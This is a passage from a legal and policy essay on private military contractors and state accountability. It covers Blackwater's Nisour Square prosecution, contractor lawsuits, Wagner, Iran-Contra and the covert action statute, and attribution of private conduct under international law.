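Iraq could not prosecute Blackwater's guards for anything they did under their contracts. The American-led occupation authority had given contractors immunity from Iraqi courts in its Order 17, which it revised in June 2004, the day before it handed power to an Iraqi government. The United States could waive the immunity but did not. It lasted until 2009, when a new agreement between the United States and Iraq ended it for American contractors.

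American law also had a gap. The military used to court-martial civilians who accompanied it overseas, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in decisions of 1957 and 1960. Because most federal criminal statutes don't apply abroad, American courts then had no jurisdiction over many crimes these civilians committed. Congress passed the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act in 2000 to fix this, but the act covered only people who worked for the Defense Department or its contractors. After it emerged in 2004 that some contractors at Abu Ghraib, the prison near Baghdad where Americans had tortured detainees, worked under an Interior Department contract, Congress extended the act to other agencies' contractors, but only while their jobs related to supporting the Defense Department's mission abroad.

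Blackwater's guards argued that the act still did not cover them because they worked for the State Department. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because their work supported the military's mission in Iraq, which by 2007 included rebuilding the country. Blackwater protected diplomats who were helping with the rebuilding. It had also taken over escort work from army platoons, which could then go back to training Iraqi forces. This reasoning applies wherever the military has a large mission, but the act might still not cover an embassy guard in a country without one.

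The State Department's inquiry almost ended the prosecution because its officials had required the guards to give statements straight after the shootings. The Constitution bars prosecutors from using compelled statements against the people who made them, and a judge dismissed all the charges in 2009 because the statements had influenced witnesses. The appeals court revived the case in 2011, and prosecutors started again with a new team and a new grand jury. By then it was too late to charge Nicholas Slatten with manslaughter, so they charged him with murder, which has no time limit.

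In 2014 a jury convicted Slatten of murder and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter and firearms offenses. Slatten received a life sentence and the others 30 years each. In 2017 the appeals court ordered a new trial for Slatten because the jury had not heard another guard's statement that he had fired the first shots himself. The court also found the 30-year terms, which a firearms statute had made mandatory, unconstitutionally harsh in these circumstances. Slatten's second trial ended without a verdict, and his third ended in another conviction and life sentence. The other three received new sentences of 12 to 15 years in 2019.

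President Donald Trump pardoned all four men on December 22, 2020. The prosecution had shown that American courts could convict contractors for killings in a war zone, though it took more than a decade of work. The pardons showed that the victims' protection still depended on the government that had hired the guards.

### What the wartime contracting commission found

In 2008, Congress created the bipartisan Commission on Wartime Contracting to examine spending in Iraq and Afghanistan. The commission's *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011) estimated that the government had lost between $31 billion and $60 billion to waste and fraud, out of a projected $206 billion in contracts and grants. More than 260,000 contractor staff worked in the two wars in 2010. The number of contract specialists across the government had grown by only 3 percent between 1992 and 2009, so few people could check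 what the companies did.

The commission concluded that agencies were hiring contractors by default because they no longer had their own staff to do the work. It found the "inherently governmental" standard of little help in a war zone, since officials tended to assume that any task outside the category was safe to contract out. It wanted them to weigh the operational, political and financial risks each time, and to phase out private guards for some tasks. In parts of Afghanistan, for example, companies protecting supply convoys were using American taxpayers' money to pay off local warlords and the insurgents US soldiers were fighting. A few weeks after the commission's report, the White House's procurement office added combat to its list of work that contractors may not do.

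After Nisour Square, the State Department created 45 new posts for special agents so that one could ride along on most Blackwater missions, and it put cameras in the vehicles. It could evidently have supervised the guards more closely from the start.

### Suing the contractor

Lawsuits by victims of American contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan have been slow and mostly unsuccessful, even though victims can sue without a prosecutor's cooperation and a presidential pardon cannot release a company from paying damages.

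The longest case came from Abu Ghraib, where the company CACI had supplied interrogators to the army. Former detainees sued it in 2008. The courts threw out their ordinary injury claims, partly because of Order 17, and left them with claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. In 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring in torture and other cruel treatment. Just Security reported that the jury awarded each of three plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages. An appeals court upheld the $42 million verdict in March 2026.

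The verdict stood for another five months. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges may not create new grounds for suing under the 1789 law. At most, that law still covers wrongs that lawyers of the time would have recognized: violating safe-conducts, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. The detainees argued that CACI had acted much like a pirate, cruelly, for profit and without a sovereign's authority, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). The appeals court had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March, but on August 28 it ordered the case dismissed. Salah Al-Ejaili, one of the plaintiffs, said afterward that the jurors' belief in their stories was "the most important part of the case", in a statement released by the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), which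 represented the plaintiffs.

On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative employed at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, blew himself up near a crowd gathering for a race. The explosion permanently disabled Specialist Winston Hencely, an American soldier who had stopped to question him. The army had screened Nayeb, knew of his past with the Taliban and approved him under a policy of hiring Afghans. Fluor, the contractor responsible for supervising him, was supposed to keep him in constant view when he was away from his work site, but he walked around the base unescorted for almost an hour, wearing a bomb he had built with tools he had no reason to borrow. The army's investigators held Fluor primarily responsible. Hencely sued the company for negligence under South Carolina law.

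Lower courts dismissed the suit on a theory of "battlefield preemption". They reasoned that because a federal statute protects the government from claims arising out of combat, it must also displace state-law claims against contractors under military command, even when the contractor had broken the military's instructions. The Supreme Court rejected that theory by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on April 22, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the statute protects the government, not its contractors, and that nothing in the Constitution bars every lawsuit connected with a war. He cited the *Flying Fish* affair, in which a captain had to pay for a wartime seizure even though he was following orders.

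Contractors keep two narrower defenses. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a manufacturer is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of dangers it knew about. In that case, a pilot had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward. The government had specified that design, so the manufacturer couldn't have followed both its contract and a state rule requiring a safer hatch. *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940) protects a contractor that does exactly what the government asked, as long as the government had the authority to ask for it. Neither defense helped Fluor, because Hencely sued over conduct that the army had "neither ordered nor authorized".

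Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, predicted that the trial would become a trial of the army. Fluor planned to blame the officers who had let a former Taliban member onto the base, so a jury would have to judge a wartime decision, perhaps under Afghan law. This is a serious practical objection, especially since South Carolina's rules could make Fluor pay for the army's share of the fault. But Congress can protect contractors by statute, as it has for companies that carried out atomic weapons tests, and it had not done so here.

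*Hencely* gives contractors a good reason to follow their instructions and to get them in writing. It does less for people harmed by a contractor that followed its instructions. A company that disabled a foreign training cluster exactly as an agency approved could invoke *Yearsley*, and its opponents would have to show that the agency had no authority to approve the attack. If the company's code escaped and shut down a hospital, *Hencely* would make it much harder for the company to argue that the attack's military purpose protected it from a lawsuit.

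### A company that did not officially exist

Wagner first appeared in eastern Ukraine in 2014, under the command of Dmitry Utkin, a former officer in the special forces of Russian military intelligence. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a caterer with large state contracts, handled its money and business dealings. It trained at Molkino in southern Russia, next to a military intelligence base. Prigozhin sued journalists who connected him with Wagner before announcing in September 2022 that he had founded it.

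Russian law makes it a crime to recruit, train or finance mercenaries. Parliament has considered several bills to legalize private military companies but passed none. The ban did not stop Wagner from growing, but it gave the Kremlin leverage over Prigozhin, because it could have prosecuted him at any time. It also supported the official line that Wagner was separate from the state. When Mali's military rulers negotiated with Wagner in 2021, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that they had turned to a private company and that the Russian government was not involved.

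The denials got Wagner's men killed at Khasham, in eastern Syria. On the night of February 7, 2018, about 500 fighters loyal to the Syrian government, many of them from Wagner, attacked a base where American special forces were working with Kurdish-led allies. There was a gas plant nearby, and a company linked to Prigozhin had a deal with the Syrian government for a quarter of the output of oil and gas fields its men recaptured. American officers called their Russian counterparts on a line the two militaries kept open to avoid clashes, and the Russians said the attackers were not theirs. Defense Secretary James Mattis later testified that he then ordered the force "to be annihilated".

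American aircraft and artillery struck the attackers for about three hours, and no Americans died. US officials estimated that the strikes killed 200 to 300 fighters, but didn't say how many were Russian. Moscow eventually acknowledged that several dozen citizens of Russia and other former Soviet countries had been killed or wounded, but insisted that none were servicemen. Deniability had probably kept two nuclear powers out of an open confrontation, but it had also left Russia unable to acknowledge the men as its own in time to save them.

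### Moura

Wagner's fighters arrived in Mali at the end of 2021 to help the army against jihadist groups. On March 27, 2022, a market day, Malian soldiers and foreign fighters landed by helicopter at Moura, a jihadist-controlled village in central Mali, and kept it surrounded for five days. In May 2023, the UN human rights office concluded that the troops had killed at least 500 people, including about 20 women and seven children, and had executed most of them after the initial fighting. It also found that the troops had raped or otherwise sexually abused at least 58 women and girls.

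Mali's government said that its forces had killed 203 "terrorists" and called the UN's report biased. It had refused to let the investigators visit Moura, so they relied on interviews, satellite images and other records. Their report used the term "foreign military personnel" without naming Wagner, but the United States and other governments said that the men belonged to Wagner. Neither Mali nor Russia has convicted anyone. Whether Russia is legally responsible for the fighters' actions depends on the rules of attribution, but people in Moura had no contract, prosecutor or court through which to seek redress.

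### The mutiny and the Africa Corps

In the summer of 2022, Wagner began recruiting in Russian prisons. It offered convicts a pardon in return for six months at the front, and enlisted nearly 50,000 of them. Records obtained by the BBC and the Russian news site Mediazona show that almost 20,000 Wagner fighters died in the battle for Bakhmut, most of them prisoners. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, publicly accused the Defense Ministry of starving his men of ammunition. In June 2023, the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by July 1, which would have ended his independence.

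On June 24, Wagner seized the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent an armored column toward Moscow. Wagner shot down several Russian aircraft and killed their crews. The column stopped about 200 kilometers short of the capital after Belarus's president brokered a deal, and prosecutors dropped the charges. President Vladimir Putin then disclosed that the state had fully funded Wagner, paying it more than 86 billion rubles, or about $1 billion, in one year. A few weeks later he told a newspaper that Wagner "does not exist" because Russian law did not provide for it. Prigozhin and Utkin died when their plane crashed on August 23.

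Deniability therefore caused problems inside Russia too. Prigozhin had his own command, his own income abroad and tens of thousands of men who owed their freedom to him. This made him much more like Weber's feudal vassal than Blackwater ever was. The State Department could replace Blackwater, and did in Baghdad in 2009, after Iraq refused the company a license.

The Defense Ministry took over most of Wagner's foreign business and set up the Africa Corps, a force under its own command that recruited many Wagner veterans. Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving Mali, and the Africa Corps stayed. In the Central African Republic, where Wagner guards the president and has interests in gold and timber, Russia pressed the government for much of 2025 to accept the Africa Corps instead. Russia can hardly deny responsibility for the Africa Corps, as it once did for Wagner, because the force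 belongs to its own ministry.

### Do contractors behave worse than soldiers?

Contractors and soldiers seldom do the same work in the same places, so the records of Blackwater and Wagner are weaker evidence than they seem that contractors are more likely than soldiers to abuse force.

The best figures on Blackwater come from its own incident reports, which the committee's staff compiled. From January 2005 to September 12, 2007, its guards fired their weapons in 195 incidents, and they fired first in 163 of them. That is a high share for a force limited to self-defense, though firing first is not always wrong, because a guard who waits for a car bomb to explode may be killed. Prince pointed out that guards had fired on only 56 of 1,873 missions in 2007, or about 3 percent. He also agreed with a congressman's figure of 38 incidents on 6,254 missions in 2006. The staff's table lists 61 incidents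 for that year, which is still only about 1 percent of missions.

DynCorp and Triple Canopy worked under the same contract as Blackwater, so comparing the three companies controls for some differences. Up to April 2007, Blackwater had 168 shooting incidents, DynCorp 102 and Triple Canopy 36. Blackwater fired first in 85 percent of its incidents, DynCorp in 62 percent and Triple Canopy in 83 percent. Blackwater's larger total partly reflects its larger force and its work in Baghdad, but Triple Canopy fired first at nearly the same rate in the quieter south. All of these figures come from the guards' own reports, and in at least one fatal case guards tried to cover up what they had done.

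None of this evidence compares contractors with soldiers. American troops also shot at drivers who came too close to checkpoints and convoys, but there is no comparable count of those shootings. In a RAND Corporation survey published in 2010, some military and State Department personnel who had served in Iraq said they had seen armed contractors behave in arrogant or needlessly threatening ways, but on the whole respondents did not think that contractors were "running wild". However, they were judging people who protected Americans, and the survey did not include Iraqis.

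Soldiers do not always face stricter justice than contractors. In November 2005, US Marines killed 24 Iraqis at Haditha, including women and children in their homes. Prosecutors won one conviction, for negligent dereliction of duty, and that Marine served no prison time. The Blackwater guards convicted over the Nisour Square shootings spent years in prison before they were pardoned. But the military could court-martial its men without first arguing over jurisdiction.

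Wagner's record is even harder to interpret, because a government that wants a brutal campaign will hire people willing to conduct one. ACLED, an organization that tracks political violence, reported in 2022 that 71 percent of the violent events involving Wagner in Mali, and 52 percent of those in the Central African Republic, targeted civilians. But Mali's army had killed civilians before Wagner came. Wagner's men at Moura may have behaved as they did because they were private contractors, because they were recruited to do so, or because the Malian commanders beside them wanted it done.

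The switch from Wagner to the Africa Corps offers a rough test of whether state command reduces abuses against civilians, since many of the same fighters now answer to Russia's defense ministry. It has not clearly done so. Refugees from Mali told the Associated Press in late 2025 that the new force was also killing and raping villagers and burning their homes. ACLED linked fewer civilian deaths to Russian fighters in 2025 than in 2024, but the Africa Corps also went on fewer offensives, which may explain the drop.

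Defenders of contracting have better evidence on cost. The Congressional Budget Office found that Blackwater cost about as much as an army unit doing similar work, and the government could let the contract lapse once the war was over. The committee's staff calculated that a Blackwater guard cost $1,222 a day, more than six times as much as a soldier, but they left out much of what a soldier costs, including the time at home between deployments, which the CBO counted. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) found contractors cheaper than State Department employees in four cases out of five. Guarding the Baghdad embassy cost $78 million a year under contract, compared with an estimated $858 million with government staff.

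That saving had little to do with private efficiency. The company charged about $39,000 a year for each embassy guard, while the department assumed it would send only Americans and employ a second person at home for each one abroad. In the fifth case, the escorts in Baghdad, the work required security clearances and the contractors cost more, at $380 million against $240 million for government employees, although recruiting and training those employees would have added $162 million at the start. Contracting was therefore cheapest for fixed posts, where the guards had the least to decide, and most expensive for the convoys, where a mistake was most likely to kill someone. GAO did not compare the quality of the work.

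### Gaza and Haiti

In May 2025, the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a new American organization with Israeli and US backing, began handing out food at a few fenced sites in Gaza. Armed Americans working for the company UG Solutions guarded the sites. By the end of July, the UN human rights office had counted 859 people killed near the sites while looking for food, most of them by the Israeli military.

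The accusations against the guards are narrower. Two contractors told the Associated Press that colleagues had fired live rounds, stun grenades and pepper spray when the crowds posed no threat. Anthony Aguilar, a retired US Army officer who had worked at the sites, said publicly that he had seen guards shoot at unarmed people. UG Solutions said his account was false and that it had dismissed him for misconduct. The foundation said nobody had been shot at its sites and the gunfire on the recordings came from outside. After 20 people died at one site on July 16, the foundation blamed armed agitators for a crush, while Gaza's health ministry blamed the guards' tear gas. The BBC later reported that UG Solutions had hired at least ten members of an anti-Islamic motorcycle club, one of whom led its team in Gaza. The company said it did not screen people for hobbies or affiliations unrelated to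 their work.

The foundation closed its operation that November and said it had delivered more than 187 million meals. American prosecutors would have had trouble using the statute from the Blackwater case, because the guards worked for a private foundation rather than a federal agency. The War Crimes Act applies to Americans abroad but covers only grave offenses.

Haiti's government hired Erik Prince to help fight the gangs that controlled most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. In March 2025, a task force under the prime minister began attacking the gangs with explosive drones, with help from Prince's new company, Vectus Global. That August, Prince told Reuters that he had a ten-year agreement, under which Vectus would also help collect taxes on goods crossing the Dominican border. He said he would consider the work a success when people could drive from the capital to the northern city of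 Cap-Haïtien without gangs stopping them. Haitian officials credit the drones with halting the gangs' advance on the last neighborhoods the state held.

Human Rights Watch reported in March 2026 that the drones had killed more than 1,200 people in under a year. Most were alleged gang members, but at least 17 were children. Several of the children died in one strike in September 2025, as a gang leader prepared to hand out presents for his birthday. The government had not published its agreement with Vectus, so Haitians could not check whether a police officer or a Vectus employee was choosing the targets.

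## Can a government use private parties to escape its legislature's limits?

A government can hide a private force from its own legislature as well as from the public. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, the main purpose of the secrecy was to keep Congress from finding out. Congress had cut off money for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, but White House staff kept them supplied for two years through private companies, foreign gifts and the profits of secret arms sales to Iran.

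### What Congress had forbidden

The limits, called the Boland Amendments after House Intelligence Committee chairman Edward Boland, were conditions attached to annual spending bills. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the House and Senate investigating committees, traces how the amendments' wording became stricter.

The first Boland Amendment, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from supporting armed groups "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua". It passed the House by 411 votes to 0. The Reagan administration read "purpose" to mean only the American purpose. On that reading, it could arm rebels who openly wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas, as long as the United States had another aim, such as stopping arms shipments to guerrillas in El Salvador. A year later Congress capped the aid at $24 million, and the money ran out around June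 1984.

The strictest version, Boland II, took effect in October 1984, after newspapers revealed that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbors. It barred the CIA, the Defense Department and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" from using available funds to support military operations in Nicaragua, "directly or indirectly". The law allowed the president to ask Congress to lift the ban after February 1985. Reagan did, and the House refused by 248 votes to 180. Congress then relaxed its position in steps. It approved $27 million for food, clothing and medicine in August 1985, allowed some communications and intelligence help that December, and approved $100 million in new aid in October 1986.

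### From the CIA to the Enterprise

Reagan had told his staff to keep the contras together "body and soul". The job went to Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy for the president. At the suggestion of CIA director William Casey, North recruited Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general. Secord and his business partner, Albert Hakim, built a network of offshore companies and Swiss bank accounts that they called the Enterprise.

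At first the Enterprise only sold weapons to the contras, who paid with donated money. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) found that Reagan and his aides secretly raised $34 million from foreign countries between June 1984 and early 1986, including $32 million from Saudi Arabia. Private Americans contributed another $2.7 million. North had helped fund-raisers collect about $10 million from such donors, some of whom got a photograph with the president, but the fund-raisers spent much of the money on their own salaries and expenses.

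In July 1985 North began steering the gifts directly to the Enterprise, which became a supply service for the contras. By the summer of 1986 it had five aircraft, about 20 paid airmen, an airstrip in Costa Rica, a Danish freighter and secure communications equipment from the National Security Agency. Its crews dropped weapons to contra units inside Nicaragua. North also authorized David Walker, a British expert in guerrilla warfare, to carry out military operations in Managua, the capital.

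Hakim testified that he was never sure whether North or the two partners controlled the Enterprise's money. He said the Enterprise was private when that suited whoever had designed it, and "when they didn't want it to be a private organization it wasn't".

When members of Congress asked about press reports in 1985, national security adviser Robert McFarlane assured them that the NSC staff was obeying the letter and spirit of the law. In October 1986 Nicaraguan forces shot down one of the planes and captured a crewman, Eugene Hasenfus, and Reagan denied any government connection with the flight. These denials were meant mainly for Congress, unlike Russia's denials about Wagner, which were largely for foreign governments. North testified that the Soviet, Cuban and Nicaraguan press already knew about his operation.

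### Where the money went

Iran was the Enterprise's largest source of income. Despite a US arms embargo on Iran, Reagan approved Israeli sales of American missiles to the country in 1985 and direct American sales in 1986, hoping to free Americans whom militants were holding in Lebanon. The Enterprise collected the buyers' money in advance, paid the CIA for the weapons and kept the difference. In February 1986 it received $10 million for 1,000 antitank missiles, paid the CIA $3.7 million and spent about $800,000 on transport and other expenses.

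The accounts in *Iran-Contra Affair* cover four deals, with sums here in millions of dollars:

| Deal | Received | Paid to the CIA | Surplus |
|--|--|--|--|
| 18 Israeli antiaircraft missiles, November 1985 | 1.0 | none | 0.9 |
| 1,000 antitank missiles, February 1986 | 10.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Antiaircraft missile parts for Iran and replacement missiles for Israel, May to August 1986 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
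| 500 antitank missiles, October 1986 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Total | 31.3 | 12.2 | 16.1 |

The committees calculated from the bank records that less than a quarter of the surplus reached the contras. The Enterprise had about $1 million before the first Iranian deal and later received $2.4 million in gifts for the contras, but it spent $7.2 million on them. The other $3.8 million must have come from the missile sales, and this was the "diversion" that made the affair notorious. John Poindexter, who had succeeded McFarlane and approved the diversion, testified that he thought the contras were getting the entire surplus.

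The Enterprise took in nearly $48 million and spent $35.8 million, which left $12.2 million. Secord, Hakim and Thomas Clines, a former CIA officer who bought the weapons, took $4.4 million of that in commissions. Another $2.2 million went to business ventures and personal expenses, including payments for Secord's Porsche that he called a loan. The other $5.6 million was still in the accounts when the operation collapsed.

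The partners profited from the contras too. Their commissions averaged about 38 percent of the cost of the weapons, although Secord had said 20 percent, and nobody had negotiated the rate with them. *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, a chapter of the later report by prosecutor Lawrence Walsh, describes how they hid their profits by creating a shell company called Defex S.A., after their Portuguese supplier Defex, so that the money would look like payments for arms. One shipment, for which they had paid suppliers $3.1 million, never reached the contras. The Enterprise got $1.2 million for it in a resale to the CIA, and the partners still paid themselves more than $861,000 in "profits". They did not bear the loss, because the money had come from gifts and missile sales.

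### A covert service outside the budget

North testified that Casey wanted a permanent, self-financing "off-the-shelf" organization that could run covert operations anywhere, beyond supplying the contras, without ever needing money from Congress. Casey died before he could testify, and two of his senior CIA colleagues denied that he would have approved such an organization.

Whoever had the idea, the Enterprise was moving toward it. A chart that Hakim commissioned in 1986 showed some companies collecting money, others holding it for operations in South America, the Middle East and Africa, and others carrying out particular jobs, so that exposing one would not bring down the rest. The partners had put $4.2 million in reserve. They had also bought the freighter for other secret missions and paid for radios for a foreign political party.

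The Enterprise even conducted diplomacy. In October 1986 North left Hakim to negotiate with Iranian officials. Hakim openly hoped to profit from Iran's $15-billion-a-year market if relations with the United States recovered, which gave him a reason to agree to almost anything. He offered 500 more missiles for "one and one half" hostages and promised a plan to get Kuwait to free 17 prisoners convicted over bombings whose targets included the American embassy there. Poindexter testified that Reagan had approved these terms. But Secretary of State George Shultz recalled that when Reagan heard about the prisoners that December, he looked "like he had been kicked in the belly".

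As Congress prepared to restore military aid in 1986, the Enterprise tried to sell its Central American operation to the CIA. Its manager valued the planes, airstrip and supplies at about $4 million and offered to lease them for $311,500 a month as an alternative. The CIA was reluctant to associate itself with the network. If it had agreed, taxpayers would have paid for equipment that the Enterprise had bought with donations solicited by officials and profits from selling the government's own missiles.

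### The power of the purse

The Constitution lets the government spend public money only when Congress has appropriated it. The committees' majority argued that a president who wants a program must therefore persuade Congress to pay for it. If officials can raise the money elsewhere and still direct how it is spent, a refusal by Congress has no effect. A foreign donor may also expect a favor that Congress never agreed to. North proposed giving aid to one Central American country as a reward for helping with arms shipments.

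Eight Republican members of the committees, including Cheney and Broomfield, disagreed. Their *Minority Report* argued that the Constitution protects a president's freedom to talk to other governments and to encourage citizens to do lawful things that serve the national interest. Since Congress cannot ban such conversations directly, they said, it cannot ban them by attaching conditions to money either. They accepted that Congress could have stopped the whole government from spending anything on the contras, including salaries, as it had done for rebels in Angola in 1976. But they thought Boland II was narrower, covering only agencies "involved in intelligence activities", a phrase from a 1980 law that, in their view, deliberately left out the NSC.

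The argument about conversations is serious and may well protect a president who asks Saudi Arabia to send money straight to the contras. It helps North much less, because he was running the air drops from a government office on a government salary. The dispute over the phrase "involved in intelligence activities" is closer. The majority answered that the NSC staff met that description when it took over the CIA's work, since otherwise the White House could defeat any such ban by moving the job to a different office.

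The NSC staff's conduct counts against the minority's reading. The only written opinion from the time that supported it came from Bretton Sciaroni, the lawyer for a White House intelligence oversight board, who assumed that the NSC had no operational role. He later agreed that nobody had given him the facts. Poindexter acknowledged keeping the opinion quiet because Congress might have closed the supposed loophole if it had learned of it.

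Cheney and colleagues criticized some of the administration's conduct. They thought Reagan should have vetoed Boland II and fought for the policy in public, and they called deceiving Congress a fundamental mistake. They found no justification for the diversion. In their view, the Constitution gives presidents wide discretion in return for accountability, and Poindexter had undermined that bargain by hiding the decision from Reagan. They expected covert operations to keep needing people who work for profit, but the lack of accounting controls on the Enterprise troubled them.

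### Convictions, reversals and pardons

A panel of judges appointed Walsh as independent counsel in December 1986. He charged fourteen people, eleven of whom were convicted or pleaded guilty. Juries convicted Poindexter on five counts and North on three, including one for accepting a home security system that Secord had paid for. An appeals court threw out both men's convictions because their testimony to Congress, given under a promise of immunity, might have influenced witnesses. Compelled statements later caused similar problems in the Blackwater case.

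Secord and Hakim pleaded guilty to lesser charges and received probation. Clines, who had underreported his Enterprise income to the tax authorities, was the only one of the fourteen to go to prison. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, including McFarlane and former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger, whose trial had not begun.

Prosecutors had also charged North with conspiring to run an illegal covert war. They dropped that count because the administration would not release the secret documents needed for a trial, so no jury ever judged the central scheme.

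Independent Counsel Walsh's *Executive Summary* concluded that senior officials had broken laws and executive orders. The committees had blamed a "cabal of the zealots", but Walsh traced the affair to two policies that Reagan himself had set. Walsh found no evidence strong enough to prosecute Reagan for authorizing the illegal parts.

### The covert action statute

Congress had relied partly on informal promises. In 1986 Casey agreed to notify the Senate Intelligence Committee before any continuing operation received significant military equipment for the first time. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Casey reportedly made this promise several months after Reagan had secretly authorized the missile sales to Iran.

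In 1991 Congress wrote stricter rules into law. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines a covert action as a government activity meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the government's role. The president must first sign a written "finding" that the action is necessary for identifiable foreign policy goals and important to national security. In an emergency, the finding can be put in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot retroactively approve an action, as Reagan tried to do in December 1985 for a missile shipment the month before. It also cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any statute.

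Each finding must list the agencies taking part, and those agencies' contractors must follow either the CIA's rules or written rules of the agency concerned. The finding must also state whether the president expects any third party outside the government's control to pay for the action or play a significant part in it. A finding for an operation like the Enterprise would have had to disclose that outsiders were involved, though not who they were.

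The president must normally report a finding to the intelligence committees before the action starts, but can limit the report to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. The committees cannot veto the action, so if they object, their main remedy is to persuade Congress to cut off the money.

The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* also bars any agency from spending money on a covert action without a finding, whether or not Congress appropriated the money. Intelligence agencies also may not fund an activity for which Congress has denied funds. But the definition of an intelligence agency again depends on whether an office is "involved in intelligence", so part of the old argument about the NSC could return. The finding requirement covers every part of the executive branch.

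### What the statute leaves open

In 1990 Congress passed a bill under which an official's request that a foreign government or private citizen carry out a covert action would itself have counted as a covert action. President Bush refused to sign it, objecting that diplomats could not tell which conversations would count as requests. The version that became law in 1991 left the provision out. It still requires the government to report covert actions that others carry out "for or on behalf of" an agency, but an official who only hints that an attack would be welcome can plausibly deny that anyone acted on the government's behalf.

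The statute also sets no deadline for informing the committees when a president gives no advance notice. The president must inform them "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Reagan kept the sales to Iran from Congress for more than ten months under a rule with the same wording.

Some secret operations fall outside the legal definition of covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) confirms that the rules apply to computer attacks when the government uses them as covert action. But the statute exempts "traditional" military and law enforcement activities, and in 2018 Congress classified clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities. The armed forces must report many of these operations to the armed services committees instead, under rules that do not require a presidential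 finding. If the military hired a company to disable the foreign training cluster, it could try to operate under those rules.

The largest gap is private money. Every source of the Enterprise's income depended on North's help or on government property, so rules about funds available to agencies would have covered much of what it did. A large technology company could pay for an attack on the cluster from its own revenue and use its own engineers and servers. Officials who secretly asked it to do so would still need a finding. If they broke that rule, however, Congress could not stop the operation by refusing to fund it. It would have to rely on criminal laws, such as those against hacking and private expeditions, which the same administration would be in charge of enforcing.

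## When does international law hold a state answerable for private force?

The American government could decline to prosecute a company that wrecked the foreign cluster, but the other country could still make a claim under international law against the United States, rather than the company. It would have to show that the attack broke an obligation the United States owed it, and that the attack counts as an act of the United States. Governments do not answer for everything their citizens do, so disputes about private force often depend on attribution.

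### Whose act was it?

The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The UN General Assembly elects the commission's legal experts to set down and develop international law. International courts treat most of the articles as binding custom, even though they are not a treaty.

Article 4 covers the state's own organs, such as its army, police and ministries. Whatever they do in an official capacity is the state's act, and under article 7 this remains true when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The US Marines are part of such an organ, so their killing of civilians at Haditha was an act of the United States whether or not anyone had ordered them to shoot.

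Article 5 covers people and companies outside the government whom the law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", as long as they are using that authority at the time. The commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose arrests are acts of the state but whose ticket sales are not. Private prison guards can also fall under article 5, and article 7 then makes the state answerable even if a guard beats a prisoner against the rules.

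The commission did not define "governmental authority", much as American officials could not explain "sovereign powers". It conceded that beyond a certain point, what counts as governmental depends on a society's history and traditions. The commentary suggests looking at what the powers are, how the state conferred them, what they are for, and how far the company must account to the government for using them. It adds that the law must specifically authorize the conduct as an exercise of public authority, which makes the category narrow. A company that does soldiers' work under an ordinary contract, with no statute or regulation behind it, may therefore fall outside article 5. The accountability factor also means that a government can strengthen its argument that a company was not exercising public authority by demanding fewer reports from it.

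Under article 8, the company's legal status doesn't matter. A private person's conduct counts as the state's if that person was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Even an informal request is enough if someone can prove it. But according to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take the risk that a private party will carry them out unlawfully. Responsibility then depends on whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A state that had effective control of the operation remains responsible even if the people carrying it out ignored particular instructions.

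A state can also take on responsibility afterward. Under article 11, private conduct becomes the state's to the extent that the state "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own, which requires more than praise. The leading example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, did not attribute the militants' initial attack to Iran. But Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and declared that the hostages would stay until the United States met Iran's demands. The court held that this decision turned the continuing occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

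### How much control is enough?

The strictest answer comes from the case Nicaragua brought against the United States at the ICJ in 1984, during the contra war. In June 1986, the court held the United States responsible for attacks on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations by Latin American agents whom US officials had paid and directed. The United States had also financed, trained, armed and helped organize the contra rebels, and Nicaragua wanted it to answer for murders and kidnappings they had committed. The court refused because nobody had shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which those crimes took place. Even decisive American help in choosing targets and planning was not enough by itself.

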